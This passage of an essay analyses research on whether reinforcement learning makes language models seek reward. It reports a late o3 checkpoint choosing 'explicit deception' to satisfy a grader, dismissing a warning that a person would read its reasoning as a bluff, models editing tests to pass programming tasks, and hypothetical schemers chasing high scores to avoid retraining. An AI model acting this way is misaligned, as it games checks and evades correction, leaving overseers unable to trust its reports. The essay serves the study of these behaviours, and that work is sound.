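|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
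| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the first condition, breaking the promise both finishes the task and earns the reward, so a model that seeks only to finish the task would act the same as one that seeks reward. In the second condition, breaking the promise finishes the task but earns no reward, while keeping it earns the reward but leaves the task unfinished. The late checkpoint gave up the task about nine times in ten.

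Following the grader fits the same checkpoint's behavior in both conditions. Honesty could explain why it kept its promise in the second condition, but not why it broke its promise 87 percent of the time in the first. A commitment to finishing tasks doesn't fit both results either.

Percentages can hide changes near 0 and 100, so Højmark and colleagues measure most of their gaps in log odds. On that scale, the difference in the table is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

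The model's written reasoning sometimes shows the conflict openly. In one attempt, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership regards a broken promise as a failure, and that its own answers are usually graded by whether the code passes its tests. It then decided to go ahead with a plan it described as "explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way.

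The same pattern appeared in a second environment, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports for a regulator. The grader's supposed preferences had little effect on the early checkpoint but a large effect on the late one.

### How good a test is it?

This experiment comes closer to a valid test for separating reward from task completion than the ones on small networks. The documents let the late checkpoint learn that getting reward and completing the task now required different actions, without rewarding it for either choice. Its behavior in the two conditions shows that it could do both. Its earlier training had certainly reinforced finishing programming tasks, but both copies had that habit, so it can't explain the difference between them.

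The documents may still have done more than change beliefs. At the early checkpoint, both sets made the model much less likely to break its promise than it was before reading any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more prominent in general. This makes each percentage hard to interpret on its own, though it would affect both copies.

A late checkpoint might also be better at absorbing documents or at recalling them when they matter. The small gaps between users, leadership and European law don't rule out this explanation, because a model that had always slightly favored the grader, and then got better at recalling the grader's preferences, would show a growing gap only where the grader was involved. Højmark and colleagues examined explanations of this kind, including that later checkpoints reason for longer, and concluded that none accounted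 for the growing gap.

The researchers also tested the method on models trained to please a known party. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming exercises, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favored the grader. Alternatively, the measure may be biased toward the grader. A constant bias would matter for the claim that a given model is reward-seeking, but much less for the claim that o3 became more reward-seeking.

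The largest gap in the evidence is that all the o3 checkpoints come from one training run, which is not enough to tell whether reinforcement learning usually has this effect on language models. Results varied little when the researchers repeated the document training five times on a smaller model, with the measured rates staying within about six points of one another.

The result also depends on how the model interpreted the grader. Even if the leadership wants honesty in general, a model might infer that the people who set this exercise want what their grader rewards. It would then follow the grader to do its assigned task, like a network that uses displayed rewards to work out which boxes count. Setting the grader against users and leadership makes this explanation less likely, but ruling it out would require documents saying that the grader is faulty and that the people who set the exercise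 regret what it rewards.

### An odd number or an even one

A simpler experiment makes it harder for a model to misunderstand the task. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the late o3 checkpoint answered 4.

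*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variations on this test. The model can produce an odd number as easily as an even one, so difficulty can't explain its choice. The late checkpoint followed the hint about reward more often than both the early checkpoint and the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

The researchers changed the hint's label to test whether the model would follow any conspicuous hint, as if it must be there for a reason. During training, the model increasingly followed hints labeled "score" or "grade" as well as "reward", but it didn't follow those labeled "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to what the number meant.

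They also hid the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. The late checkpoint worked out the hint by reasoning alone and then followed it. It still sometimes followed hints after the prompt said that this was misaligned and unwanted, and even after a warning that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed. In some of these cases, it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the warning was a bluff.

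These variations are strong evidence against the model only trying to help and misreading the instructions. But the hint and the instructions both appear in the prompt, so the model can suspect a test, a problem that the training on documents was meant to avoid. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* notes that the model repeatedly goes through nearly every plausible interpretation of the prompt. The experiment therefore measures which interpretation the model leans toward, and this shifted toward reward during training.

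### Why would a model want to please its grader?

Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between what they call terminal reward-seeking, in which a model values the grader's approval for its own sake, and instrumental reward-seeking, in which it wants approval as a means to something else. For example, a model might expect low scores to lead to retraining that would remove its long-term goal. It would then follow the grader as faithfully as a model that likes high scores for their own sake.

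Redwood Research's work on fitness-seekers suggests other possible motives. A model may want reward only in the current episode. It may want influence over how deployed AI systems behave, and do what is rewarded because training preserves rewarded behavior. Or it may be a schemer, which wants long-term power and uses high scores to get it. If the model believes that its grader rewards finished tasks and that its scores affect its training, all three motives give it a reason to break the promise. The likelihood ratio between them is then close to 1, as it was between reward-seekers and outcome-seekers in chess.

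Suppose a model believed that a grader would score its answer but that nobody would ever use the score. A model that seeks reward in the current episode would still follow the grader, but one that seeks influence or power would have no reason to. This difference matters for safety because a model that follows graders only as a means to something else has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect what it seeks.

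Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagree about how much the results show. One argues that a schemer would be foolish to follow such an obvious hint, because doing so would expose its misalignment and invite correction. On this view, the late checkpoint probably just wants reward in the episode. One of the researchers replies that the model had not yet gone through any safety training, so it had no reason to think exposure would harm it. It might also reason, perhaps correctly, that nobody would do an expensive retraining because of one odd number.

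The researcher concludes about the late checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is". Asking the model doesn't help, because questions about reward lead it to reason at length about what the questioner wants to hear. But the researcher doubts that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term plan, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks.

I think the reply is right that following the hint is strong evidence against a schemer only if the model expected to be punished for it. Nothing in its training had taught it to expect that, so which of these motives it had is much less settled than the finding that its behavior came to depend on the grader.

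### Does reward hacking show that reward is the target?

Many language models cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. People often call this reward hacking and cite it against Turner's claim that trained agents don't generally optimize reward. Turner replied in 2025 that "reward hacking" covers both pursuing the reward signal for its own sake and finding solutions that the designers didn't intend. He thinks nearly all observed cases are the second kind, and that his claim was only about the first.

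As evidence, he cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an experiment designed to lead a Claude model by small steps toward rewriting its own reward function. By his count, the model rewrote it in 8 of 33,000 trials. He also warns against relying on what models write about reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be repeating what it has read about AI, or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

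Højmark and colleagues agree that cheating doesn't imply reward-seeking. A model could learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without any thought of the grader. But their results suggest that training a model to cheat does more than build such habits. They applied their method to two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, which the models learned to pass by editing the tests. The figures are the average gap in the grader's favor when the models chose between two ways of building a list in code.

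| Model | Original version | Version trained to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests. Learning only to edit tests would not explain why the cheating models started building lists the way the grader favored. Redwood Research had also noticed during training that the gpt-oss model learned reward-seeking more readily than the Kimi model, which matches the size of the changes.

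The o3 results also avoid Turner's objection about what models write, because they are based on what the model did under different beliefs. They come close to meeting his original definition of a reward optimizer. When the late checkpoint believed the grader rewarded honesty, it chose reward over finishing the task in about 91 percent of attempts. It is less clear whether the model does so reliably, as the definition requires, because the researchers tested honesty in only two environments.

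Turner has since made a stricter prediction. He expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that both makes this choice more than 70 percent of the time across diverse tasks and tries to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. In the promise experiment, the late checkpoint did what its grader would reward but did nothing to the grader. The result therefore doesn't refute his prediction, even though his definition might count the checkpoint as a reward optimizer.

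### What carries over to planners trained on games

In 2025, Turner also withdrew one of his earlier arguments. He had argued in 2022 that reward-seeking could become a network's main goal only if it appeared early in training, when the network has not yet learned anything about reward. Since reinforcement learning strengthens computations that already exist, there would be no reward-seeking computations for it to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about reward, graders and AI training before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts that such a model may already have thoughts about seeking reward, and that reinforcement learning could turn them into a goal. He adds that a model may have picked up the idea from its training text that clever AI systems always want reward, and may seek reward because it classes itself as such a system.

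Turner no longer applies his argument to language models, but it still applies to the Sokoban network. That network starts with random weights, its training includes no text about graders, and nothing in its training distinguishes a grader's verdict from boxes on targets. By contrast, the late checkpoint of o3 could represent what the grader rewards, what the leadership wants and the difference between them, which it learned about from text.

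The growth of reward-seeking in o3 is therefore weak evidence about AlphaZero or the Sokoban network. It shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to follow the grader in a model that already understands what a grader is, but not that reinforcement learning creates that understanding in a network that lacks it.

Metoyer's agents resemble the Sokoban network more closely, since they also started with random weights and learned by a policy-gradient method. But most of the agents with a reset button never learned their task, and Metoyer didn't test whether any of them planned, so we can't infer from their failure what a competent planner would choose.

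None of these experiments offers a choice between reward and the task outcome to a planner trained only on a closed game. CoinRun doesn't either, because the coin still gave reward after the researchers moved it. The method used on o3 can't be applied directly to the Sokoban network, because that network can't read documents.

An experiment that trains a language model on chess could bridge part of the gap. A researcher could measure how strongly the model follows its grader, then train it by reinforcement learning on chess alone, with a reward for winning. Afterwards, one copy would be told that the grader now rewards draws while the people running the games still want wins, and another copy would be told the reverse. If the model's tendency to favor the grader had grown during the chess training, a closed game would have made it more reward-seeking even though reward and winning had always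 coincided in that game. If the tendency had stayed the same, the growth seen in o3 would more likely depend on something in its own training tasks, such as graders that the model could examine or deceive.
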